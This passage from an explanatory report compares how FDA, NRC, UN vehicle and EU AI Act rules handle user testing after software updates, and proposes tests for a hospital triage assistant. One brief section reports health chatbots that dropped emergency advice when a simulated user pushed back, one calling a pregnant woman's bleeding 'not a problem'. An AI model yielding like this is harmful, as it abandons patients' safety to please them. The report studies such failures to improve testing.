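- D. Given the history and complexity of the interface, and how well the existing safeguards work, should the FDA see a new user test?

For the alarm screen, the answers to A and B are clearly yes. To answer C, the company needs a use-related risk analysis, which lists every user task, what could go wrong with it, what harm could follow and what prevents that harm. A nurse might press where the button used to be and silence the wrong patient's alarm. That patient could get worse without anyone noticing, so silencing an alarm is a critical task. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends judging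 use errors mainly by the severity of the harm, because their probability is very hard to determine, so the company doesn't have to estimate how often this would happen.

Question D leaves the most room for judgement. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* that a company can explain why it doesn't need a new test if the existing safeguards still work and it includes objective evidence. The earlier draft, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), had no question D, so any change that affected a critical task led straight to a test. The alarm screen would probably still need a new test. In the FDA's closest example, an infusion pump gets a colour touchscreen with new icons in place of a monochrome screen, and the agency expects a full report with a new user test.

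Many regulators outside the US rely on IEC 62366-1, an international standard for the usability of medical devices, under which the company would follow a similar process. The company describes "hazard-related use scenarios", such as a nurse silencing an alarm while two others are sounding, and selects which ones to include in a final test, called a summative evaluation. It can adjust the effort to the extent of the change and reuse results from an equivalent interface if it explains why they apply.

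### What the validation test involves

The FDA calls the final test human factors validation. Representative users carry out the critical tasks on the finished design, in conditions realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use. After a change, the test can be limited to the tasks that the change affects.

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If nurses respond to the alarms and technicians set the limits that trigger them, the company should test at least 15 of each, or 30 people in total. IEC 62366-1 gives no minimum. *What is an appropriate sample size?*, a book chapter on usability testing, notes that regulators who rely on the standard don't specify a number either.

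Several of the FDA's recommendations are meant to stop participants from doing better than they would at work:

- The company's own employees shouldn't take part, except in rare cases.
- Participants get the same training as real users, followed by a gap of at least an hour and sometimes days, because people forget.
- They can consult the instructions, but the tester doesn't tell them to.
- They don't describe their thoughts aloud while working.
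- The test includes dim light, distractions or several alarms at once if these could affect how people use the device.

The company defines success for each task in advance. Testers watch for use errors and "close calls", in which someone makes a mistake but corrects it before it can cause harm. They record how long a task takes only if speed matters medically, as it would for an alarm. Afterwards they interview each participant about every error, since people often don't notice their own mistakes.

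The test has no pass mark. The company looks for the cause of each error and decides whether a better design could prevent it. If it could, a serious error counts against the device even if only one participant made it. If serious errors remain, the company has to show that it can't practically reduce them further and that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. Promising to fix the problem in the next version isn't enough, nor is adding a warning to the manual without testing whether it works.

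This is a demanding test of the new screen, but it isn't a user regression test, because nobody has to measure how well nurses did with the old one. The guidance also doesn't recommend choosing 15 nurses who have used the old screen. Nurses who had never used it would not reach for the old button out of habit, so the test could miss the error that the risk analysis predicted. A company could avoid this by treating experienced users as a separate group. The FDA would probably accept that, since it counts experience with a device among the characteristics that affect how people use it.

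The guidance does mention a comparison when a company changes a device to fix a known problem with its use. The tester shows participants the old and new designs and asks which is better and whether the change will prevent the error. The answers can reveal an unforeseen problem, but they are weak evidence that the fix works. Wang and Yin suspected that people expect any new version to be an improvement, and participants may expect this even more when the tester has just explained what was wrong with the old one.

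### A new algorithm behind the same screen

The FDA would expect much less if the company changed only the algorithm behind the alarm screen. In one of the FDA's examples, a company keeps the interface the same but improves the software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. The answer to question B is no, so the company only has to send a conclusion and a short summary explaining why the change doesn't affect how people use the device.

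But experienced users can do worse after an update even if the screen stays the same, as Bansal and colleagues' players did. The FDA's definition of a user interface includes the logic by which a device operates, so a new algorithm arguably changes the interface. The lesion example suggests that the agency doesn't interpret the definition that broadly.

The FDA responds that these categories determine only what a company submits. The company must still validate its design, and to the same testing standards whether or not the agency sees the results. That is true, but a company that has just declared that a change doesn't affect users has little reason to test it with them.

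### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A maker of AI-enabled devices may want to retrain its model every few months, but each significant change could normally require a new submission. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on these plans, explains. The plans are optional, and the law allows them for any kind of device.

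FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second specifies how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and inform users, and what results a new version must achieve. The third assesses the risks of each change and of all the changes together. If a new version fails its test because of the change itself, the company records the failure and doesn't release that version.

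In one example, which is very close to the alarm software above, a company wants to retrain its model to give fewer false alarms. The plan allows this if the false-alarm rate falls significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that trigger an alarm, stays within a fixed non-inferiority margin of the original version. Comparing with the original is important because, if each update were compared only with the previous version, a margin of two percentage points could let five updates take sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

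The company can run this whole test on stored data, so it doesn't measure how nurses will respond. Suppose a hospital has 100 emergencies. The old model catches 90 of them and gives 900 false alarms, while the new one catches 88 and gives 300. The share of alarms that are real rises from about one in 11 to more than one in five. Nurses might respond faster as a result, which could easily outweigh the two extra missed emergencies. They might also come to rely on the alarm and check less often on patients who haven't triggered it, including the 12 whose emergencies the system misses.

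The guidance is less clear about whether a plan can include changes to the user interface. It lists three kinds of suitable change: improvements in measured performance, new or additional inputs, and certain changes in use, such as retraining the model for a particular group of patients. The list doesn't include new screens, but it isn't exhaustive, and the guidance doesn't exclude them. An appendix suggests that the company consider whether users need to interact with the device during testing and how to deal with "clinical usability". A company could therefore propose a new alarm screen along with a user test and a pass criterion. It would have to convince the FDA, which wants planned changes to be specific and testable and encourages companies to discuss them before applying.

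In one example, which is close to a change of display, a program that analyses skin lesions becomes available on more smartphones. The plan allows this if the phones' cameras meet a minimum specification and the analysis is as accurate as before. A result that is clear on one screen might be harder to read on another, but the example doesn't mention testing whether doctors read it correctly.

### Control rooms at nuclear plants

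The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a test that comes closer to comparing old with new. NUREG-0711, a guide that NRC staff use to review control-room designs, calls it integrated system validation. The guide doesn't bind the companies that design or run plants. The binding rules, which are broader, require control-room designs to reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles and determine which changes a plant can make without the NRC's approval.

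In an integrated system validation, complete crews run a simulator that reproduces the displays, alarms, controls and behaviour of the plant. They follow the real procedures through ordinary operation, equipment failures and accidents. The crews consist of the kind of operators who will work in the control room, and they can't include members of the design team. Some trials use the smallest crew the plant allows. NUREG-0711 sets no minimum number of crews.

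The testers measure whether the plant stays within its safety limits, whether the crew completes its tasks correctly and in time, how well the operators understand the situation, and how heavy their workload is. They decide beforehand which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help explain the results. If the crews fail a pass/fail measure, the company has to resolve the problem before the NRC's reviewers accept the design.

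The pass level can come from a safety requirement, expert judgement, the results of other systems, or a benchmark such as how crews perform in the existing control room. Suppose crews have to isolate a leak within 15 minutes, and they take 11 minutes on average in the old control room and 14 in the new one. The new design meets the requirement but does worse than the benchmark. A company that tested only against the requirement would not find out that the upgrade had cut the crews' average margin from four minutes to one.

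For a change to an existing plant, the guide recommends a validation if the change alters the operators' tasks, makes those tasks faster, more complex or more demanding, or affects displays and procedures in ways that could make performance worse. A minor change that should have little effect on workload or errors may not need one.

The NRC also adjusts its own review to the risk. Under another guide, NUREG-1764, its staff consider how much a change in operators' actions could add to the risk of reactor core damage, then choose one of three levels of review. If a plant wanted operators to start an emergency pump that used to start automatically, the change could get the most thorough review. A change to an action that hardly matters for safety would get very little review. This measures risk more directly than asking whether the interface has changed, as the FDA does, because automation can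 change what operators have to do without changing much on the screen.

### Software updates for cars

Two United Nations regulations cover updates and driver assistance in cars. They are binding in countries that apply them under a 1958 agreement on vehicle approval, including EU countries. The US isn't part of that agreement and lets carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA examined the Autopilot remedy only after Tesla had released it.

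UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to have a certified system for managing software updates. Before each update, a carmaker must assess whether the new software affects anything the authorities approved for the car to be sold. If it does, the carmaker may need an extension or a new approval. The carmaker must also check whether the update affects safety or changes the car's functions in other ways.

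If a downloaded update fails to install, the car must be able to return to its previous software or a safe state. The carmaker must also tell the owner what the update is for and how it will change the car's functions. But the regulation doesn't require a test of whether drivers understand this notice or drive safely after the update.

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and adjust the speed while the driver remains responsible. The system must monitor whether the driver is paying attention and give stronger warnings if they aren't. The carmaker must also design it to prevent foreseeable misuse, excessive trust and confusion about which functions are on. The approval authority examines the carmaker's evidence and has the system tested on a track and on public roads. After release, the carmaker must monitor safety and report problems.

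These rules cover many of the problems in the Autopilot recall, including drivers not noticing that the steering assistance has switched off. But the regulation doesn't set a minimum number of ordinary drivers for a test or a level of performance they must reach. A carmaker may well run a study with ordinary drivers to support its application. If it later changes the warnings in an update, Regulation 156 requires it to check whether the approval still holds, but neither regulation automatically requires it to repeat the study.

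### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding and applies across many industries. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Under Article 14, the company that develops such a system must design it so people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.

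Article 14 doesn't require a test with users. Article 9 does require testing, against measures and thresholds that the company sets in advance, but it doesn't require users to take part. A company could therefore use design documents, instructions and a stop button to try to show that it complies. These would be weak evidence that people can oversee the system. The radiologists in the mammography experiments were free to overrule the AI's suggestions, but they often followed wrong ones.

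The Act also requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the high-risk requirements, after a "substantial modification". This assessment doesn't automatically include a user test either. A substantial modification is a change that the company didn't plan for in its first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the company specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications, much as under the FDA's change control plans.

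Suppose the doctor's readmission system counted as high-risk. The replacement has the same purpose and is more accurate overall, so its developer could argue that the update isn't a substantial modification. The new errors on elderly patients would be a reason to disagree, because they might affect whether the system is still accurate enough for its purpose and whether the doctor can oversee it. But the definition has no measure of new errors that would settle the question.

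These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment moved the start date for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### How the rules compare

| Rules and status | What triggers a new test or review | Participants | What testers measure | Pass criterion |
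|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA human factors validation (guidance) | A change that affects critical tasks, unless the company can justify not testing | At least 15 per user group | Use errors, close calls, understanding | No serious errors that a better design could prevent |
| IEC 62366-1 (voluntary standard) | Depends on the extent of the change and its risks | Representative users, no minimum | Use errors and difficulties in hazard-related scenarios | Remaining risk is acceptable |
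| FDA change control plan (optional, based on law) | Each planned change | None by default | Usually the model's performance | Limits fixed in the plan |
| NUREG-0711 (guidance for NRC staff) | A change that significantly affects operators' tasks or workload | Operating crews, no minimum | Plant safety, crew performance, awareness, workload | Limits fixed in advance, sometimes from the old control room |
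| UN Regulation 156 (binding where it applies) | Every update needs an assessment | None | Effects on approved systems and safety | The approval still holds, or the authority extends or replaces it |
| UN Regulation 171 (binding where it applies) | A change that affects the approval | No required sample of drivers | System behaviour, warnings, driver monitoring | The authority accepts the evidence and test results |
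| EU AI Act (binding, high-risk duties from December 2027) | A substantial modification | None specified | Compliance, including human oversight | The system meets the legal requirements |

The most detailed descriptions of user tests are in guidance and voluntary standards. Binding rules mostly specify what a product must achieve and let the company choose the evidence. This gives regulators some flexibility, since a test that suits an alarm screen may not suit a car. It also lets a company follow the law on updates without ever comparing how well people use the old and new versions.

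### Whether these tests find faults

The FDA argues that many use errors cannot be anticipated without watching people use a device. This is plausible, and the chapter on sample sizes mentions a study suggesting that five test sessions can produce many of the findings of a much larger study. But finding usability problems in a new design is different from finding how an update harms experienced users. Neither source measures how often a repeated test catches that harm before a release.

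The success rate of repeated user tests is hard to measure from public records. Companies usually send their test reports to the regulator without publishing them, and they can fix any fault a test finds before anyone outside hears about it. Faults that a test missed are more likely to become public. Boeing's unrealistic simulator tests of MCAS are a well-documented example, but one such case can't establish the success rate.

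A regulator could collect better evidence by recording which user-related faults in updated products were found in a validation test and which were found only after release. It would also have to record how often companies skipped the test, because a low number of faults found in testing could simply mean that few companies had run the test.

### Yearly tests and weekly releases

Even if these tests work well, they suit products that change about once a year. A company with two groups of users would need at least 30 participants for each full test. If it released an update every week and tested each one with new people, it would need 1,560 participants a year. It would also have to train them, wait, interview them, investigate every error and perhaps test again before the next release.

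Regulators mainly reduce the burden of repeat testing by requiring less of it when a change matters less. The FDA allows a company to test only the affected tasks, and a change control plan can cover routine retraining. The NRC saves its most thorough reviews for the riskiest changes. These approaches are sensible, but they assume someone can tell in advance which changes will affect users. After several weeks of testing, Anthropic expected its limit on answer length to be harmless, but the limit made Claude Code worse.

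Small changes can also add up. A company might move one button, rename another and raise an alarm threshold in three separate weeks, and reasonably decide each time that it doesn't need a user test. A nurse returning from a month's leave would meet all three changes at once. The FDA's change control plans partly address this by requiring the company to assess the combined effect of the planned changes and compare each new version with both the original and the previous one. A company could do the same for its screens by comparing each release with the last version it tested with users.

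Some updates also come from outside the company. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that when a product contains another company's language model, a new version of that model can change how the product behaves even if the product's own code stays the same. A rule that depends on the manufacturer noticing a change would then fail, unless the manufacturer keeps the model version fixed by contract or keeps testing the model.

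## What a user test before an update can check

A developer can build a user regression test from methods that researchers and regulators have tried separately, such as replaying stored cases, switching experienced users to a new release and planting faults. Combining these methods into one test before a release is a proposal, and nobody yet knows how well the combined test works.

Suppose a company sells a triage assistant to 40 hospitals. When a patient arrives at the emergency department, a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor, on a scale from 1 (immediately) to 5 (can wait). The assistant recommends a level and shows its confidence, such as "85%", and the nurse then enters a level herself. The company plans an update that introduces a new model and replaces the confidence percentage with a coloured label. When the label is green, the software also fills in the recommended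 level, so the nurse only has to confirm it. All the figures in this example are invented.

### From a list of changes to critical tasks

The company first lists every change, even those that seem too small to matter, then works out which of the nurse's tasks each one affects.

| Change | Task it affects | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Deciding how urgent a case is | The nurse trusts it for patients it now gets wrong |
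| Label instead of percentage | Deciding when to double-check | "Green" includes cases she used to check |
| Level filled in automatically | Entering the level | She confirms it without assessing the patient |
| Vital signs moved to a second screen, to make room for the label | Checking the recommendation | She doesn't see a dangerous reading |

If the assistant rates a sprained ankle too high, it wastes a doctor's time, but a patient can die if it rates a heart attack too low. The critical tasks are therefore to notice when the assistant has rated an emergency too low and to override that rating.

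The company should also count how many steps it takes to override the assistant. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. In the old release, the nurse had to enter a level whether or not she agreed with the assistant. In the new one, she can agree with one click but needs several to disagree.

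### Replaying stored cases

Before recruiting anyone, the company runs both models on 20,000 past visits for which doctors later determined how urgent each case was. The table shows how often each model rated an emergency too low.

| Patients | Emergencies | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 120 (6%) | 80 (4%) |
| Over 75 | 500 | 15 (3%) | 30 (6%) |

The new model is better overall but worse for patients over 75, the group for whom nurses had the most reason to trust the old model. The company could retrain the new model at this point. Replay can't show how many of the 30 errors nurses would catch, but it does supply realistic faults to plant in the user test.

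### Who takes part and what they see

The company recruits nurses who have used the old release for at least six months, because only they have habits that the update could disrupt. It also recruits newcomers, to see whether future staff can learn the new release. Everyone gets the notice and training that the hospitals plan to give their staff.

The experienced nurses start with a session on the old release and then switch to the new one. In the larger comparison described below, a randomly chosen half of them stay on the old release. All the patients are invented, so mistakes harm nobody.

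Each nurse then assesses 21 patients. The assistant recommends the right level for 20 of them. Its recommendation for the other is a seeded fault based on the replay. This patient is an 80-year-old man whose heart attack shows only as tiredness and low blood pressure, and the assistant gives him a 4. The new release shows the 4 with a green label, and the old one shows it with "95% confident". He appears after at least 20 minutes, because Parasuraman and colleagues found that people had become worse at catching failures by then. The phone rings now and then, and colleagues ask questions, as they would on a normal shift.

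Each nurse encounters only one fault, because a nurse who has caught one will look harder for the next. The 20 sound cases provide the false-alarm rate for a signal-detection analysis.

### Limits to fix before the test

The company mainly measures the share of nurses who correct the seeded fault before the man goes to the waiting room, and the share of sound cases that get the right level. It also records time, overrides and whether the nurse looked at the vital signs. It leaves satisfaction out of the decision because approval ratings looked good before OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update.

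Before anyone takes part, the company writes down these rules:

- If even one nurse in a small panel misses the fault, and the recording or interview traces the miss to the update, the company fixes the cause and tests again with other nurses.
- In the larger comparison, the share of nurses who correct the fault may be at most 10 percentage points lower with the new release. For sound cases, the margin is 5 points.
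- No patient group in the risk analysis may have more missed emergencies than before.
- The number of nurses is fixed. The company may stop early if the new release is clearly harmful, but it may not keep adding nurses until the release passes.

The last rule is there because results fluctuate. A company that checks the results after every few nurses and stops as soon as they look good will pass some bad releases by chance.

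Doctors and nurses should help set the margins, which is easier if the company expresses them as numbers of patients. The new model rates 40 in every 1,000 emergencies too low. If the share of these errors that nurses correct fell by 10 percentage points, they would miss four more emergencies per 1,000. A hospital might reasonably refuse to accept that, and the test would then need a smaller margin and more nurses.

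### What a panel of 15 can reveal

The company first runs a panel of 15 experienced nurses and 15 newcomers, the FDA's recommended minimum for each user group. If a problem affects one experienced nurse in ten, the chance that at least one of the 15 runs into it is

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79.

If the company waited until two nurses had made the same mistake, the chance of acting on the problem would fall to 45%. For a problem that affects one nurse in a hundred, the chance would be only 14% even if the company acted after one nurse made the mistake.

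In the example, two experienced nurses confirm the 4 for the man with the heart attack. The recordings show that neither opened the second screen, which now shows his blood pressure. The newcomers all catch the mistake because they learned in training to open that screen, so a test with only newcomers would not have revealed the problem.

The company moves the vital signs back to the main screen and tests 15 other experienced nurses, all of whom correct the fault. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18% (a one-sided 95% bound). If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures among 15 nurses is (1 − p)¹⁵, which is about 5% when p is 0.18.

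### Showing that performance has not dropped

To rule out a large drop, the company needs a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new release is worse than the old one by more than the fixed margin. Suppose a share p of nurses succeed with either release and the margin is δ. With a 5% chance of wrongly passing a release that is worse by exactly the margin, and an 80% chance of passing one that is as good as the old release, each group needs about

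n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ δ²

nurses. The two numbers in brackets come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| Success rate with the old release | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 112 per group | 446 per group |
| 50% | 310 per group | 1,237 per group |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed. The 50% row matters because people often catch far fewer than 90% of faults, as Dissanayake and colleagues found with programmers. The formula also assumes the new release is as good as the old one. If the new release lowered the success rate from 90% to 88%, which is within the 10-point margin, the company would need about 189 nurses per group to keep the 80% chance of passing.

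The company expects a 90% success rate and recruits 112 experienced nurses per group. That is also enough nurses for the narrower margin on sound cases, because each nurse judges 20 of them. One nurse's 20 results aren't independent, since a careful nurse tends to be careful throughout. If the correlation between them is 0.05, the required number of judgements per group rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, from 446 to about 870, which takes 44 nurses.

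| Measure | Old release | New release | Difference | Lower 95% bound | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded fault corrected | 101 of 112 (90.2%) | 99 of 112 (88.4%) | −1.8 points | −8.6 | −10 |
| Sound cases with the right level | 2,016 of 2,240 (90.0%) | 2,061 of 2,240 (92.0%) | +2.0 points | 0.0 | −5 |

The new release passes on both measures. If 96 nurses had corrected the fault instead of 99, the lower bound would have been −11.6 and the release would have failed, even with an observed drop of only 4.5 points. Failing such a test means the company has not ruled out a drop it had decided was unacceptable, which doesn't prove that the update is harmful.

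### The release decision

Both groups saw the same recommendations, so the comparison measures the effect of the display but not the effect of the new model's accuracy. To estimate the share of emergencies that would go unnoticed, the company multiplies the share of emergencies that each model rates too low by the share of nurses who missed the fault.

| Per 1,000 emergencies | Old release | New release |
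|---|---|---|
| All patients | 60 × 9.8% ≈ 5.9 missed | 40 × 11.6% ≈ 4.6 missed |
| Patients over 75 | 30 × 9.8% ≈ 2.9 missed | 60 × 11.6% ≈ 7.0 missed |

The update would reduce missed emergencies overall but more than double them among patients over 75. Under the rule about patient groups, the company doesn't release it.

By the same calculation, nurses would miss no more older patients than before only if the new model rated at most 25 in 1,000 of those patients' emergencies too low, or 12 of the 500 in the stored cases. The company can retrain the model with a heavier penalty on new errors, then replay the stored cases to check whether it meets this limit. If the green label appears about as often as before and is right about as often, the company could reasonably rely on the comparison it has already run.

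These estimates depend on one invented patient, and nurses may find other emergencies easier or harder to recognise. Nurses probably also catch more faults in a test than at work. If the true miss rates were three times higher with both releases, the new release would still be worse for older patients by the same factor, but three times as many people would be harmed.

The company also needs to record which version each result belongs to. *AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) describes app-development software that requires a person to inspect and approve a candidate release again after any later change. The software also stores results from simulated users separately from those of real people, which makes it harder to confuse the two.

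### Matching the test to the change

Running both tests before every update would be expensive. A panel of 30 and a comparison of 224 require 254 people, so a company with weekly releases would need 13,208 participants a year. Most updates don't justify this. A cheaper approach, also a proposal, uses three levels of testing.

| Level | When to use it | Example from the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
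| Automated replay | Every release | Routine retraining |
| Replay and a small user panel | A change that touches a critical task | New wording on the confidence label |
| Full validation, with a panel and a comparison | A change in the user's role | The software fills in the level, so the nurse checks instead of deciding |

If six of the year's 52 releases needed a 30-person panel and one needed full validation with 254 people, the company would need 434 participants, about 3% of the original number.

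Replay should cover more than accuracy. Zhou proposes a framework for regulated software with a separate set of tests for each kind of risk. The tests include questions with known answers, requests outside the product's purpose, attempts to extract private data and comparisons between groups of people, and they can run automatically after each change. Zhou applied the framework to an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform.

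The weak point is deciding which level a change belongs to, because a harmful change can look harmless, as Anthropic's limit on answer length did. A company could check its judgement by picking four routine releases a year at random and running a panel on each, which would add 120 participants. If those panels kept finding problems, the company would know it was classifying too many changes as routine.

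A small company may be unable to find 224 experienced users. With 50 per group, it could still test for a drop of 15 points. It should then tell its customers that it has ruled out only a drop of that size.

### Urgent safety fixes

Sometimes the current release is hurting people, and delaying a fix for a user test leaves them at risk. Suppose a fault in the triage assistant causes two missed emergencies a week, and a panel would take three weeks. Waiting would lead to six missed emergencies. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the fix causes a new problem, which would lead to five missed emergencies a week for two weeks before the company withdrew it. Releasing the fix immediately would cause 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1 missed emergency on average. Waiting would be better only if the chance of a new problem were above 60%.

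The company will rarely know these numbers well, but it can use rough estimates to see whether the decision is close. It may also have safer options. If the last update introduced the fault, the company can restore the previous release, which nurses already know. It can also switch off the faulty function, although nurses who have come to depend on it may then do worse for a while.

If the company does release the fix early, it should still run the replay, which may take only hours, and tell nurses what has changed. It can run the panel straight after the release. The update should contain only the fix, so that the company doesn't release an unrelated redesign without its test.

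### Simulated users

Another way to save money is to replace the nurses with language models that simulate them. In 2026, several research teams compared such simulated users with real people.

Simulated users can find faults in a system. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya with more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation. The chatbots often recognised an emergency but stopped treating it as one when the simulated user played it down. One agreed that a pregnant woman's bleeding was "not a problem". The researchers had to script this kind of resistance because simulated users are unrealistically cooperative by default. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells simulations, but anyone can read such a conversation and see that the advice is dangerous. The conversations don't show how often real patients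 would behave this way.

Simulated users are less reliable for estimating how well people will do. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators acted as customers of the same airline and shop assistant. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users, which gave more information at once and complained less about mistakes. On a 100-point index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. When the researchers told one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

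A change of simulator can also look like an effect of the update. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the shop assistant the same and changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The simulations also matched some people better than others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A hospital that relied on simulated patients could therefore miss a problem that mostly affects one group.

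Researchers disagree about whether simulations can predict which of two versions will do better. *SimGym* (2026) claims that they can reliably predict the outcomes of A/B tests in online shops. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) found that a simulation predicted the direction of the effect in 70% of 67 past marketing tests at a large online retailer. Always guessing "better" would have been right in 57%, and the effects were so small that repeating a real test would have given the same direction only about 69% of the time. The simulation also greatly exaggerated the size of the effects, whereas Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, found that a model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect that headlines had on real readers. Both papers reduced the error by calibrating the simulation against human data, which a company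 would first have to collect.

Simulated users also respond to screens differently than people do. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT models' clicks with those of 3,431 people who had marked where they would click first on a web page, app or diagram. The models' clicks differed significantly from people's in 53% of the tasks, and neither detailed descriptions of the users nor a newer reasoning model solved the problem. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells user research tools, which gives them an interest in this conclusion, although the gap is large.

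For the triage assistant, the most important question is whether simulated nurses would trust the system as much as real ones do. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, repeated an experiment in which people read the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The closest model's reliance rates still differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. When an answer about college mathematics began with uncertain wording, people relied on it 14.6% of the time, while one model did so 83.3% of the time. The models also predicted poorly how reliance varied between subject areas. The best model's average error was 8.3 points, while assuming no variation would have given an average error of only 4.6. Wang and Hu tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the largest commercial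 models might do better.

Habit and inattention are even harder to simulate. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent and six experienced programmers the same 84 tasks in keyboard-controlled programs. Success rates were similar, at 82.9% for the agent and 76.4% for the people, but they often succeeded at different tasks. The agent's results were a better guide to effort, since tasks that needed more keystrokes from people generally needed more from the agent (a rank correlation of 0.77). A test with the agent could therefore show a company that a new screen requires more work. But the agent started every task with a blank memory, so it had no old habits to bring to a new layout. It also made far fewer corrections, with deletions making up 0.9% of its keystrokes and 8.2% of people's.

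A nurse at the end of a shift may accept a green label because she is tired. A model told to act tired may not miss the same things she would. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found that models could reproduce known human biases but usually did not match how those biases changed after a more complex conversation. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that real people sometimes settled for a good-enough result, a behavior its simulation had not captured.

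A company could check whether its simulated nurses have realistic habits by giving them the tests that real nurses have already taken. The simulated nurses would have to miss the fault about as often as the first panel did, and improve by about as much when the vital signs moved back to the main screen. If they also matched panels that the company hadn't used to adjust them, the company could use them to choose between early designs. This is also a proposal. For now, the advice from Zhou and colleagues is more practical. They recommend running many tasks with simulators, repeating a smaller set of easy and hard ones with people, and reporting whether the conclusions agree.

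### Staged rollout

Even in a good test, real nurses know that someone is watching and that the patients are invented. A staged rollout shows how they use the new release during ordinary work, over weeks in which their habits change. It can also reveal problems that depend on a particular hospital's equipment or patients.

The triage company could release the update to two of its 40 hospitals first. If it chooses them at random from those willing to take part, differences from the others are less likely to be due to which hospitals volunteered, although two hospitals can still be unusual by chance. Before the release, it should set the limits for withdrawing the update, as it did for the user test. Since missed emergencies are rare and may take days to discover, it should also watch for earlier signs, such as fewer overrides or more patients whose triage level staff have to raise within an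 hour. It needs to check these signs separately for patients over 75.

A rollout is a poor substitute for the earlier tests. Suppose the company had skipped those tests, and the two hospitals together saw 10 emergencies a day in patients over 75. In four weeks, nurses would miss about two of the 280 emergencies with the new release, compared with about one with the old. The company couldn't distinguish that difference from chance, so it would probably extend the release to all 40 hospitals and more than double the number of missed emergencies among older patients.

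The rollout also puts real patients at risk. Hut and Masoero point out that live experiments expose customers to versions that may be worse. In an emergency department, a patient can be harmed by a release she didn't choose and may not know about. The hospital should therefore agree to the rollout beforehand, tell its nurses which release they are using, and be able to return to the old one at once. Returning would also change the nurses' work, because those who have spent a month confirming levels that the software filled in would have to start entering them again.
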